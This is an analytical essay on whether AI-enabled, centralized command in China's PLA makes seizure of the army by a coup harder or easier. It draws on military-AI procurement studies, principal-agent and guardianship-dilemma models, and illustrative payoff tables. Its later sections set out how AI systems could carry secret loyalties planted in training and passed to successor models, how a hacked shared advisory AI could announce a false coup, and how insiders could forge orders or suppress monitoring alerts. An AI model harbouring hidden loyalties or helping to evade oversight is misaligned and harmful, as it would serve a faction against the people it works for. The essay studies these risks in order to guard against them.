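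Some systems cover more of the sequence. Singer and Graham describe a PLA exercise that used the Intelligent Precision Strike System, a product of the state-owned arms maker Norinco. The system sent out drones, used their data to model the battlefield and track targets, drew up strike plans, distributed firing data to the units and carried out follow-up strikes. This shows that a commercial product can link these steps in an exercise, but not that the PLA has bought the system in quantity or that the links would hold under enemy jamming.

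Satellite work is probably at an earlier stage of automation. Kong (2026), in *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting*, reports on a system that its developers call a "brain plus tool army". They say it cuts analysis time and gets past obstacles without human help.

The PLA still appears to be weak at the kind of targeting this software is for. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of PLA weaknesses for the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the PLA could face serious difficulty in wartime with dynamic targeting. This means quickly identifying and attacking targets that nobody had planned for in advance, such as a destroyer that has to be found on the day. The study relied partly on interviews with military personnel from six countries and territories who had dealt with Chinese forces.

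### Unmanned weapons

The PLA has plenty of unmanned hardware. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous jets designed to accompany piloted aircraft. Bresnick and colleagues also report that the PLA is developing drone swarms that identify and track targets and coordinate their attacks. One request in the procurement data was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles.

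Typically, a person assigns a mission and an area, and onboard software handles navigation, spacing and object recognition. How much autonomy the weapon has depends largely on whether it sends back a picture and waits for permission to fire, or fires unless an operator stops it. Observers cannot tell from a parade which of these a vehicle does, because the difference is in the software and the rules of engagement.

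Chen writes that forward units such as drones and robotic dogs have gained more freedom to move and fire, while people keep command authority at headquarters. Developers are still adding to what the machines can do. BusinessWorld reports that a patent filing from Beihang University proposes using the Chinese language model DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions against small, slow, low-flying aircraft.

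Bresnick and colleagues expect the PLA to have difficulty putting such weapons into service. It must train operators quickly and stop its drones from destroying one another. It also lacks much of the data that recognition software needs, such as the electromagnetic signatures of foreign radars. Still, Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Xi called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI at a Politburo study session in July 2026.

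Unmanned units also change how the party controls its forces. A brigade's commander and commissar can each object to an order, but a drone swarm has neither aboard, so the party's check on it depends on the people who program it and send its orders.

### Monitoring officers and troops

The PLA could use AI to judge how well soldiers perform, whether they break rules, or whether they are politically reliable. The evidence is strongest for performance. In October 2026 PLA Daily reporters visited a Rocket Force brigade that had used AI to upgrade its simulated training. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang, Li and Mao, 2026) describes an exercise in which a drone approaches the brigade's position. A human commander judges the threat and orders the unit to its highest state of alert. When jamming fails to stop the drone, a weapon crew locks on to it while the system corrects the aim for wind, humidity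 and the target's movement.

A screen in the training center shows which squad reacted slowly and where coordination broke down. Trainers used to judge this partly by impression. A company commander told the reporters that weak points could no longer stay hidden. The article is a showcase for a model brigade, but it describes a system in use. The software measures reaction times and teamwork rather than loyalty.

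Evidence on the use of AI to monitor soldiers' discipline is weaker. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for technology to watch people on and around military bases, including gait analysis and face recognition that works on masked people. One request listed more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones. Such equipment would catch intruders as well as soldiers who were somewhere they should not be.

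Other requests went further into private life. The PLA asked for tools to recover deleted data from phones and to search WeChat and Alipay payment records for signs of gambling. It also wanted to screen the online activity of thousands of people, including their use of virtual private networks. One system would score people and issue early warnings based on how many dangerous websites they had registered on and how dangerous those sites were. These sites included gambling, loan and adult sites, all of which might expose a person to blackmail.

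It is often unclear from the notices whom the PLA wanted to watch, because "users" or "personnel" could mean soldiers, employees, civilians or suspected spies. Probasco and colleagues say only that the PLA is monitoring individuals, "possibly its own soldiers", to counter insider threats.

The record contains the least evidence about political reliability. None of the requests Probasco and colleagues describe is for software to rate an officer's loyalty to Xi or to detect a faction forming among generals. The PLA could use the tools to help make such judgments, since phone records show who talks to whom, but this is an inference. Probasco and colleagues also do not say which office would receive the warnings. An alert sent to a unit's own commissar gives the chairman much less independent information than one sent straight to the commission's discipline body.

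### The rule that a human commander decides

PLA writers consistently hold that AI may process information and suggest options, but that a human commander must make the final decision and take responsibility for it. They usually justify this on professional grounds, arguing that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war.

They also distinguish three degrees of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval. A human on the loop supervises the machine and can stop it. A human out of the loop has no part in the individual decision. According to PLA Daily articles, commanders may delegate limited autonomy as long as they keep the power to intervene.

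Lim counted how often the newspaper asserts the rule. From more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, he selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. The number of these articles explicitly stating that the final decision on AI-enabled operations belongs to a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

The increase is less striking given the growth in writing about AI generally. Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share asserting human authority rose only from just under 5 percent to about 6 percent. Lim also found that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled. PLA Daily writers have kept repeating the rule as they have written more about AI, but the counts do not show that they have become much more insistent about it.

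Lim searched the full text of each article for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases, such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". No person or automated classifier judged the articles individually, so the method can miss an article that makes the point in unusual words, and it counts a passing phrase the same as a long argument. Lim presents the numbers as a measure of how often the newspaper uses certain language. The commission controls the newspaper, so the articles show the PLA's officially approved position and reveal little about what officers believe.

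Lim uses the counts to challenge the idea that AI will stand in for weak commanders, a use that Bresnick and colleagues think may tempt the PLA. He finds almost no support for it in the newspaper, and suggests that if it is happening, the leadership is imposing it against the army's stated position. But the rule is about who approves a decision, and the procurement requests concern who does the analysis beforehand. An officer who accepts every recommendation within seconds still has the final authority on paper.

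Some PLA writing is less cautious than the newspaper. Sizov reports that in an August 2026 article in the journal China Military Science, Major General Zhu, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, proposed using algorithms to create the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Another article in the same issue described algorithms as an aid to commanders, which is closer to the usual position.

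The doctrine also doesn't specify which human decides. According to Lim, articles on the subject use operational language more than 20 times as often as the language of party control, and they generally refer to "the commander". Under the chairman responsibility system, Xi is the commander for anything important. A theater commander could quote the newspaper to defend overruling a machine, but it would be unwise to use it to defy the chairman. Lim allows that the articles may be partly meant to protect professional officers from political interference as well as from algorithms, since defending the commander's prerogatives does both.

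Chinese defense leaders have also publicly committed to keeping weapons under human control, BusinessWorld notes. Xi discussed AI with US President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, but accounts of the meeting differ. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

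An army could keep a promise of human control either by having one man approve everything or by letting thousands of officers each decide for themselves, so the promise gives little indication of how many people have that control.

### What a delay costs

Some weapons lose much of their value while their operators wait for approval from above. *Why Xi's Search for Loyalty is Strangling the PLA's Effectiveness* (Korayem, 2026) uses China's long-range anti-ship missiles as an example. These missiles fly much farther than the launching unit can see, so a satellite, aircraft or ship elsewhere must supply the target's position. The target keeps moving while that information passes from the sensor through the headquarters to the launcher.

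Korayem writes that if the whole process takes 15 minutes, a salvo of 7 to 33 missiles might have an 80 percent chance of a hit. If it takes two hours, the same chance would require more than 100 missiles.

Korayem does not name the model behind these figures or state the ship's speed and the width of the area that each missile can search, but simple geometry suggests that the figures are at least plausible. A warship at 30 knots can travel about 14 kilometers in 15 minutes and 111 kilometers in two hours. Because it could have gone in any direction, it might be anywhere in a circle whose radius grows by a factor of eight and whose area grows by a factor of 64. Each missile searches a strip of sea as it flies. If the number of missiles needed grows with the width of the circle, 7 to 33 becomes 56 to 264, and "over 100" is within that range. The figures are useful as an illustration but too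 imprecise for planning a battle.

The chairman responsibility system is also unlikely to be the cause of a two-hour delay. Korayem writes that the system concentrates even tactical authority in one man, but the published descriptions of the commission's work rules do not go that far. Xi could also approve a campaign in advance and leave each salvo to the theater command. Delay is more likely to come from the habit of passing decisions upward, which Korayem also describes. Better networks may make this habit worse, because officers who know that Beijing can see what they see have less reason to act before Beijing tells them to, and their superiors can more easily interfere in details.

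RAND (2025) lists highly centralized command networks, divided command structures and promotion for loyalty among the measures that insecure leaders use to prevent coups. It finds that armies tend to fight worse the more they focus on such measures. Jones and colleagues write that dual command strengthens the party's control but could slow a unit's response and cause confusion if the commander and the commissar disagree in battle.

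Using AI to speed up staff work does not shorten the time approval takes. If software cuts planning from an hour to a minute but approval still takes an hour, the unit fires after 61 minutes instead of 120. Any further gain has to come from faster approval. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* also warns that centralized decision-making may limit how much the PLA benefits from decision-support systems.

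### Delegating to officers or to machines

The problem becomes harder when an enemy cuts communications. Jones and colleagues recommend that the United States aggressively attack the PLA's networks in wartime, partly to create distrust between echelons and between commanders and their commissars. A unit that loses contact with headquarters can wait, let the local officer decide, or let its machines continue on existing instructions. Korayem expects many PLA units to wait for an authorization that never comes.

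Jamming also undermines the distinction between a human on the loop and one out of it. An operator who supervises a drone by radio can stop it only while the radio works. Once the link is jammed, the drone returns home, circles or attacks as programmed, and the operator is out of the loop regardless of doctrine.

A leader who distrusts his officers has some reason to prefer an AI system, which has no patron or faction and no ambitions of its own to pursue if communications fail. Nouwens suggests that if corruption continues among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command as a way around potential disloyalty. But people still have to write the instructions the system follows when it is out of contact, and it may handle an unexpected situation badly. An officer can recognize when an order no longer makes sense, but he may also disregard a sound order for his own ends.

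Some PLA writers are, at least publicly, asking for more trust in officers. In *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, Tang examined two PLA Daily articles, from February 2025 and June 2026, about front-line commanders' ability to turn a superior's intention into results. The 2025 article says these commanders should adapt to the enemy and the situation and use their forces independently to achieve their superiors' purpose. The 2026 article proposes regulations that would define which decisions a commander may make on the spot. Higher headquarters would set the objectives, and each unit would choose its own tactics.

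Tang points out that this came after the purges of 2025 and 2026, when one might have expected only demands for obedience. Other PLA discussions in 2025 had put more emphasis on getting approval from above before changing a plan. He describes an oscillation between political control and operational need, with autonomy limited to specific wartime matters. The articles set out what the PLA should do, but Tang finds no clear progress in doing it.

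If the PLA adopts such regulations, their details will affect the risk of capture as well as combat. A commander who may act alone when the enemy jams his communications needs a way to tell jamming from a deliberate cutoff by someone in Beijing. He could also falsely claim to have lost contact, and the regulations would then give him a legal reason to move troops without an order.

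## The view that a centralized AI-enabled chain makes capture harder

A commander who may act alone when the enemy jams his communications could use the same freedom against the chairman. One response is to give that freedom to as few officers as possible. If every troop movement needs an order from the center, and the center can see who has moved without one, a faction of generals would find it much harder to use troops against the chairman. On this view, the chairman responsibility system and AI support each other, because the system forbids independent action and AI exposes or prevents it.

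### The party's own case

Party writers have made the part of this argument that concerns the rules. A 2017 *Xuexi Shibao* article on the People's Armed Police called the chairman responsibility system a "secret weapon" and claimed that only this system could keep the gun in "the reliable hands of people loyal to the party". Mulvenon considers the article the most detailed explanation of the system up to 2022.

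As evidence, they cited the defeat of Zhang Guotao and Lin Biao, and they said the armed forces had more recently been in "a very precarious situation" until Xi dealt with Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou. Mulvenon found a similar claim in an earlier official article, which credited the system with a long period of peace and stability.

The 2017 article lists things the party must never allow, including making decisions without authorization, cultivating personal power and engaging in activities outside the organization. Generals planning a coup would have to do all three. If the party really enforces these prohibitions, it can prevent plots by punishing the preparations, without having to prove that there was a plot.

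Another advantage, according to Snape, is that officers now have only one legitimate source of orders. For more than a third of the three decades before Xi took over, the party's leader and the commission's chairman were different people, which could let officers choose between them. From 2002 to 2004 Jiang Zemin commanded the army while Hu Jintao led the party, although Jiang was no longer a member of the Central Committee.

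### Xi's reforms as an answer to a principal-agent problem

In *Xi Jinping in Command* (2017), the Taiwanese political scientist Chien-wen Kou explains the reforms without relying on the party's account of its history. He treats them as Xi's answer to a principal-agent problem, which arises when someone (the principal) delegates work to someone else (the agent) who may have different goals and knows more about how well he is doing the work. A car owner has this problem with a mechanic who says the brakes need replacing, because the owner cannot easily check and the mechanic earns more if he replaces them.

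A chairman with no military experience is in the owner's position. Kou thinks the system worked normally under Deng Xiaoping, who had fought in the revolution, but Jiang and Hu had to rely on generals whose advice they could not judge. The generals' interests also differed from theirs. When Jiang's supporters and Hu's argued in 2004 over whether Jiang should give up the chairmanship, Guo and Xu sided with Jiang.

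A general differs from an ordinary agent, such as a car mechanic, because he can take the place of the person he serves. In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, Gehlbach describes a model he is developing with two colleagues in which an agent can attempt a coup to become the principal.

Kou finds that Xi's solution has four parts. Xi revived the chairman responsibility system to legally define his relationship with the generals, created new bodies to command and check the army, promoted his own image as commander-in-chief, and replaced many officers. These measures cover the three standard remedies for a principal-agent problem: choosing agents carefully, monitoring them and punishing them.

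The transfers of officers are the most relevant to capture. Kou argues that frequent rotation makes it harder to plot, because it takes officers away from familiar units and personal networks. He traced the careers of 175 senior officers serving in August 2015. They had received 52 assignments at the grade just below the commission, 44 percent of them since October 2012. In a similar set of officers from Hu's time, 25 percent of assignments at that grade fell within Hu's first three years as chairman. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Hu's figures include five later years and Xi's do not. Without those years, Hu's share would be about 30 percent, still well below Xi's.

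### The argument step by step

Kou and Snape are writing about rules, organizations and people, and neither discusses AI. The full argument below is therefore partly a reconstruction.

1. Plotters need officers who can move forces before the chairman finds out. Kou's point about rotation implies something like this, but the emphasis on secrecy is a reconstruction.
2. The chairman responsibility system denies that freedom to the officers between the chairman and the troops. This follows from Snape's account, in which troop operations need the chairman's approval and the general departments can no longer block or divert his orders.
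3. AI lets the center see more and shortens the chain further. Snape describes a shorter chain as a result of the reforms, but the part about AI is a reconstruction.
4. Machines follow authorized orders and do not join cliques. This is a reconstruction too, although Nouwens has suggested that the leadership might turn to AI-enabled command to get around disloyal officers.

The argument that AI would give the chairman better visibility starts from his current reliance on commanders' briefings. Mulvenon recounts that when Xi visited the Joint Operations Command Center in April 2016, the commanders of all five theaters briefed him by video link. He saw what they chose to show him. Software could instead compare vehicle positions, fuel deliveries and network logins with the orders on file. If a brigade left its base without an approved order, the center might know within minutes instead of waiting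 for an inspection team.

Machines would make a plot harder in a different way. A general who wants to turn a brigade against the chairman usually relies on personal ties, such as officers he promoted or served with. An unmanned vehicle has no career that he could have helped. If it moves only on receiving a valid code from the center, he needs the code, and winning over the battalion commander is not enough. (This assumes that the software has no secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone else.)

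### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites a finding that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A ruler can protect himself from coups by keeping the army weak, but a weak army may lose to his other enemies.

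McMahon and Slantchev model a general who must choose between loyalty and a coup while the country faces an outside threat. Let *b* be the value of his present position, on a scale where ruling the country is worth 1. Let *p* be the chance that a coup succeeds, *q* the chance that the army defeats the threat, and *c* the cost of attempting a coup.

- If he stays loyal, he can expect *q* × *b*, since he keeps his position only if the army defeats the threat.
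- If he attempts a coup, he can expect *p* × *q* − *c*, since he has to defeat the ruler and then the same threat.

The general therefore stays loyal as long as *q* × (*p* − *b*) is no greater than *c*. Giving him more troops raises both *p* and *q*, so making the army better at defending the country also makes it more tempted to take over. A more dangerous enemy lowers *q* and makes a coup less attractive, because the general would have to win the war himself.

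McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always keep the army loyal through some mixture of rewards and limits, though this sometimes makes it less able to fight. The danger comes when the generals know more about the threat than he does, because he may then give them an army that is too weak for a large threat, or one strong enough to tempt them into disloyalty if the threat turns out to be small.

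This supports two arguments for centralization with AI. Monitoring might lower *p* without removing troops, so the chairman could tolerate a stronger army. And if he received intelligence directly, his estimate of the threat might move closer to his generals', which weakens the dilemma in the model.

Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can also be disloyal without staging a coup, by declining to defend the ruler against an uprising or a rebellion. In his account, dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to save the old ruler. They have a strong reason to fight only when a radical movement threatens the entire elite.

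Paine's *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”* models an officer's choice between fighting for the ruler and standing aside. An officer who stands aside gets *t*, the value of his prospects under the new leadership. One who fights gets *q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *γ* × *t*, where *q* is the probability that the ruler's side wins, *b* is what the officer gets in that case, and *γ* is the fraction of *t* that he keeps after fighting for the losing side. Fighting becomes less attractive as the ruler's chances get worse.

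Paine studies movements from outside the regime. If another Communist leader tried to replace Xi, *t* could well be higher, because the new leader would need the PLA and most of its officers. Standing aside may therefore be a greater danger in a struggle within the party than in a popular revolt.

### How monitoring and automation could change an officer's choice

This simplified example uses invented numbers and leaves out the outside threat and any loss from the coup attempt itself. Suppose a general values ruling the country at 100, his present career at 50 and a failed coup at 0. To succeed, he must gather his forces unnoticed and then take the capital.

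| Situation | Chance of going unnoticed | Chance of success after that | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little monitoring or automation | 80% | 80% | 64 | 50 |
| Monitoring | 50% | 80% | 40 | 50 |
| Monitoring and automation | 50% | 50% | 25 | 50 |

With little monitoring, the coup has a 64 percent chance of success and is worth more to him than his career. More monitoring raises the chance that the center catches him early, which is enough to deter him. Automation lowers the value of a coup further because some of the vehicles, weapons and communications he needs will not work without an order from the center.

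Now suppose that a rival faction or a mass uprising threatens the chairman, and the general only has to decide whether to defend him. The chairman has a 50 percent chance of surviving with the general's help and none without it. Life under the new leadership would be worth 30 to a general who stood aside and nothing to one who fought for the losing side. Fighting has an expected value of 25 and standing aside is worth 30, so the general stands aside. Monitoring does little to change his choice, because everyone can already see that he is not defending the chairman.

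Automation might give a general more reason to defend the chairman. Suppose unmanned forces under the center's direct control gave the chairman a 50 percent chance of surviving without the general. Standing aside would then be worth 15 to the general, because half the time the chairman would survive and punish him, while fighting would still be worth at least 25. A ruler worried that his officers will refuse to defend him may therefore find machines that can fight without them more useful than software that monitors them.

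Monitoring can also make loyalty less attractive, for example by flagging many innocent officers. If the general thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the chairman will purge him whatever he does, his career is worth only 37.5, less than the 40 he can expect from a coup under monitoring alone. Xi has removed five of the six officers the party appointed to the commission in 2022, so its members had reason to worry. As far as outsiders know, none of the five resisted by force. They may have thought a coup was hopeless or not seen the danger in time, and some may never have considered disobeying him.

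### A later rule and earlier victories

The party's historical evidence is weak, since both victories came before the 1982 clause. A defender of the "secret weapon" claim could reply that it refers to an older principle, that the army has one final commander, and that the clause merely put this principle into law. This reading is reasonable, but Mao was chairman in 1971 and also had enormous personal authority over the army, so his victory over Lin cannot show whether the principle or his personal authority mattered more.

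The period since 1982 is a better test, because the clause stayed in force while the chairmen changed. Deng had the final say in practice as chairman but Hu largely did not, so the clause alone does not ensure the chairman's control of the army. This weakens the party's historical claim but supports the argument for monitoring, since Xi's defenders can say that Hu had the formal authority but lacked the means to enforce it.

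The PLA may also have stayed loyal for so long for a different reason. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded in rebellion tend to last because their leaders share power with military commanders. The leaders had to delegate to these commanders during the fighting, and their shared history makes later bargains credible. Meng and Paine test the argument on African regimes, but the People's Republic was also founded by a rebel army. If their explanation applies to China, Xi may have weakened one source of the army's loyalty by reducing the standing of its senior generals.

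### Watching the watchers

Monitoring protects the chairman only if the people who do it are loyal and honest. Kou counted 60 senior military and police officers who fell in Xi's anti-corruption campaign between November 2012 and March 2016. Of these, 23 had done this monitoring themselves as high-level political commissars.

Careful selection did not solve the problem either. Xi had spent many years in provinces in the Nanjing Military Region and seems to have trusted officers he knew from there. Kou found that 13 of the 35 officers at the grade below the commission had held senior posts in that region, compared with no more than five for any other. One of them was Miao Hua, the Political Work Department head whom Xi later purged.

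The best reply is that software can be used to check the inspectors too. If the commission's discipline, audit and legal bodies each received the same raw records of movements, payments and communications, a corrupt inspector could not suppress a case by himself. He would need accomplices in the other bodies, or access to the records before anyone else saw them.

This makes corruption harder, but the center still needs trusted people. In the example, monitoring gives the center a 50 percent chance of catching the general early. If he can get half the warnings suppressed, his chance of going unnoticed rises to 75 percent and a coup is worth 60, which again makes it better than loyalty. Automation reduces that value to 37.5. The argument is therefore stronger when it does not depend on monitoring alone.

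Rulers can also watch an army by maintaining a second armed force that could fight it, a practice known as counterbalancing. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état* summarizes political scientist Erica De Bruin's finding that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have presidential guards, militarized police or other security forces outside military command.

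China has moved in the opposite direction. Until the end of 2017, the People's Armed Police came under both the commission and the State Council, the government's cabinet. Xinhua's *Armed police to be commanded by CPC Central Committee, CMC* (2017) announced that the force would come under the commission alone from January 2018. This stopped other civilian leaders from using it against Xi, which is an advantage if they are the main threat. The armed police also remains a separate organization that could resist a coup by PLA units. But anyone who captured the commission would now control both forces, and De Bruin's finding gives a reason to think a single chain is more fragile in that case.

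### Seeing everything and deciding everything

A chairman who can monitor a single battalion may be tempted to command it himself, and officers who expect this will wait for his orders. Monitoring was supposed to ease the guardianship dilemma by letting the chairman keep a strong army without fearing it, but micromanagement could make the army weak again.

Defenders of centralization can answer that the center could monitor units without making all their decisions. Software could alert the center only when a unit moved without an order and leave ordinary business to the theaters. Xi has not obviously tried to run everything himself. When he took the title of commander-in-chief in 2016, an analyst quoted by Mulvenon thought it "more political than military" and did not expect him to direct the PLA from day to day. Kou worries instead that Xi lacks the time and energy for all the fields he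 controls and may neglect some of them.

The habit of waiting for orders also affects the risk of capture. It helps the chairman against a plotter in one of the theaters who needs other units to join him, because they will stay where they are until Beijing tells them to move. But if the plotter has seized the headquarters in Beijing, it helps him, because loyal units will also wait. An army with more independent officers would be more likely to have some who noticed something was wrong and acted.

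### Orders that look valid

A machine that follows authorized orders will ignore a theater commander who lacks the right code, but it will protect and obey whoever has the code, even a usurper. A human officer ordered to surround the leadership compound might find the order suspicious, even if it came through the proper channel, and call someone to check.

If the general from the example worked in the headquarters that reviews warnings and issues codes, he could suppress enough warnings to restore his 80 percent chance of going unnoticed. He would also control the machines, so his chance of success after that might be 95 percent. A coup would then be worth 76 to him, more than in the army with little monitoring or automation, so the technology that deterred him as a field commander would now make a coup more attractive.

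A supporter of the centralizing view could accept this and still prefer the new arrangement, because few people work in such positions and the chairman can choose and watch them more carefully than he could hundreds of generals across the country. He could also require a second person to approve important orders. But that person could withhold approval from the chairman too, and Xi has spent years taking that kind of power away from his vice chairmen.

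A narrower safeguard would have the second person confirm only that an order came from the chairman, without judging whether it was wise. This would stop a forger and leave the chairman's authority intact, but it would not stop someone who could force the chairman to give the order. It would also fail if the second person had joined the plot.

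## The view that control gathers in a few offices and technical staff

Some people think that AI and centralized command make capture easier. In their view, a general in the headquarters that issues codes could do more harm than a field commander with a brigade. A plotter would need fewer accomplices than in the past, and many of them would be staff officers, network operators and engineers who command no troops.

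### Two theories of how coups succeed

In *Coup d'État* (1968), the strategist Edward Luttwak argued that plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest, instead of trying to overpower the state. He also thought a coup requires a country with a political center, because taking the capital achieves little where regional leaders hold much of the power. By this standard, the PLA became a better target after 2016, when it acquired a standing headquarters that could direct the whole force.

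The political scientist Naunihal Singh focuses more on what soldiers believe about one another. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organization Forethought, explained the theory in Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) to the podcast host Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. According to the theory, most officers want to avoid fighting fellow soldiers and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do, and a plotter has to persuade the army that he has already won.

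This is why plotters used to seize radio stations. They announced that the senior generals supported them, occupied a few well-known buildings and waited. If nobody objected, the claim became more believable. Some plotters also called the top commanders to a meeting, told them that everyone present had agreed to the coup, and waited to see whether anyone spoke up.

The theory also explains how a minority can win. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army might be enough if the other officers cannot find out what their colleagues think, even if most of them would prefer the old leader. He applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that a plotter could still succeed if 10 percent of an army's AI systems secretly served the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

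Like a radio station, the PLA's command network could broadcast one message to many people at once. If an announcement in the chairman's name reached all five theater headquarters simultaneously, each commander would know that the others had received it too. He could call a colleague to ask what was going on, but probably over lines operated by the same force that runs the network.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

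*AI-Enabled Coups*, which Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published at Forethought in April 2025, makes the fullest case that AI could help a small group seize power. They begin with the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can stall or leak. If AI could do these people's work, a small group would no longer need their cooperation. The paper describes three routes to such a coup: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access to powerful AI.

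An AI system has a singular loyalty if its builders make it obey one person or office above any law or institution. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Tensions with a rival power are rising, so the army deploys the robots before anyone has decided how they should respond to illegal orders from him.

Forethought treats a weapon's obedience to one leader above everyone else as a flaw in the command structure, but in China it would be close to the official rule. A weapon that put Xi's orders first would be carrying out the chairman responsibility system, and would be no more subverted than a loyal general. The weakness is that it would obey whoever controlled the code or signature that identifies him.

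A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to create one, because they control how the systems are trained. A compromised system could also help build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them, so the army might buy a disloyal system years after the original tampering. In China, the threat might come from a contractor's chief engineer, the head of a military laboratory, or a general with a hold over one of them.

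In the third route, which doesn't require tampering during training, a few people gain exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. They could use it to break into the army's systems or outmaneuver their opponents politically.

In one scenario that fits Singh's theory particularly well, most of an army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. A handful of senior officers, the only people cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools, break into it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This could happen without robot soldiers, but it requires commanders who trust the same decision-support system, which is roughly what the PLA is trying to build.

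### How much AI the argument needs

Davidson and his co-authors assume AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They wrote in 2025 that all three routes required far more capable systems than existed then. Singular and secret loyalties also matter only once armies or governments have deployed such systems in large numbers. But the army need not be fully automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

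In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Davidson argues that secret loyalties become potentially catastrophic once AI is as good as human experts at AI research, because a disloyal system could then tamper with its successor.

Frontier AI has improved quickly since April 2025, so it would be unwise to rely on its limitations for long. The AI that the PLA has deployed is much further than frontier AI from what the argument requires. The PLA's known systems include a planning tool that did well in simulations, a commercial strike system that units used in an exercise, and drones whose autonomy outsiders cannot judge. No published evidence shows that machines have replaced the soldiers in any PLA unit, or that commanders across the force consult a general-purpose AI system.

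A coup by autonomous weapons is therefore a future concern for the PLA. But a few people at headquarters could already forge an order, hide a warning or cut a connection, using ordinary computers and their existing access. AI adds to this danger gradually, as commanders come to depend on software that fewer people understand.

### The offices that handle an order

The commission's General Office probably handles more of the chairman's business than any other body. Its official mission, as cited in *The CMC General Office* (Wuthnow 2017), is to process all of the commission's communications and documents, coordinate meetings and convey orders to subordinate bodies. Some of the commission's smaller offices rank too low to report directly to its members and would normally go through the General Office. The General Office's staff can therefore influence what reaches the leaders and when.

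According to Wuthnow, the General Office also oversees the PLA's secrecy commission, which supervises the handling of classified information, and the Central Guards Bureau, which provides bodyguards for top party and military leaders and protects key sites. If it still does, the office that handles Xi's military papers also has authority over his bodyguards. Both duties would interest someone plotting against the leadership.

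Xi cannot sit in the Joint Operations Command Center all day, so duty officers presumably send most of its messages to the theaters and receive the replies.

Yang lists nine bureaus of the Joint Staff Department that deal with operations and command systems, including ones for intelligence, information and communications, and network information. The list comes partly from a Chinese article published in March 2023, a year before the commission created the Information Support Force, so some of the bureaus' work may since have moved to that force.

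The Information Support Force runs the network. PLA doctrine, as War on the Rocks describes it, also makes the force responsible for protecting the network from attack. Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reorganizes Space Information Support and Assurance Mission* concludes that the force has probably taken over all management of communications and the radio spectrum, including satellite links.

The force likely oversees the PLA's command platform, which Defense One describes as having AI-driven decision tools and real-time data analysis. If so, the force is responsible for both the lines that carry an order and the software that shapes what the recipient knows when the order arrives.

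The commission's discipline inspectors can remove the people who send orders, though they play no part in sending them. An inspector working with a plotter could have a loyal duty officer taken in for questioning on the evening the plotter planned to act, and would also know which officers had something to hide.

Outsiders know least about the contractors who build the PLA's software. Whoever maintains a model has to correct it, retrain it and install new versions. It is unclear how thoroughly the PLA checks these updates, or whether it could check them without the contractor's help.

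In the table below, "yes" means that published descriptions of a body's duties support the entry. "Possibly" marks an inference about what the body's staff could do in practice, whether or not the rules allow it. "No" means that no known duty suggests it.

| Body | Originate an order | Relay it | Alter it | Block it | See it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General Office | Possibly, in his name | Yes | Possibly | Possibly, by delay | Yes |
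| Joint Operations Command Center | Possibly, in his name | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Joint Staff Department bureaus | Possibly, in the commission's name | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Information Support Force | Possibly, by forgery | Yes | Possibly | Possibly, by cutting a link | Possibly |
| Discipline inspectors | No | No | No | Possibly, by detaining people | Possibly, afterwards |
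| Contractors | Possibly, through hidden functions | No | Possibly | Possibly, through a faulty update | Possibly |

How much control technical staff have depends largely on who holds the cryptographic keys. Suppose the command center signs each order digitally, using a secret key to compute a code from the text. The receiving headquarters can check the code but cannot produce a valid one for a different text. A network operator without the key could then delay or stop the order, but the headquarters would detect any change he made to it. If he also managed the keys, he could forge an order. Published sources do not describe how the PLA divides these jobs, although the division may matter more than the formal organization.

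Blocking messages is easier than commanding troops. Someone who wants a brigade to enter Beijing must send a convincing order and deal with the commander's questions, while keeping the brigade in its barracks may only require stopping a call for help from getting through. Control of the network is therefore most useful to a group that already has a few armed units in the capital and needs the rest of the army not to intervene.

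### Split duties, vetting and standing

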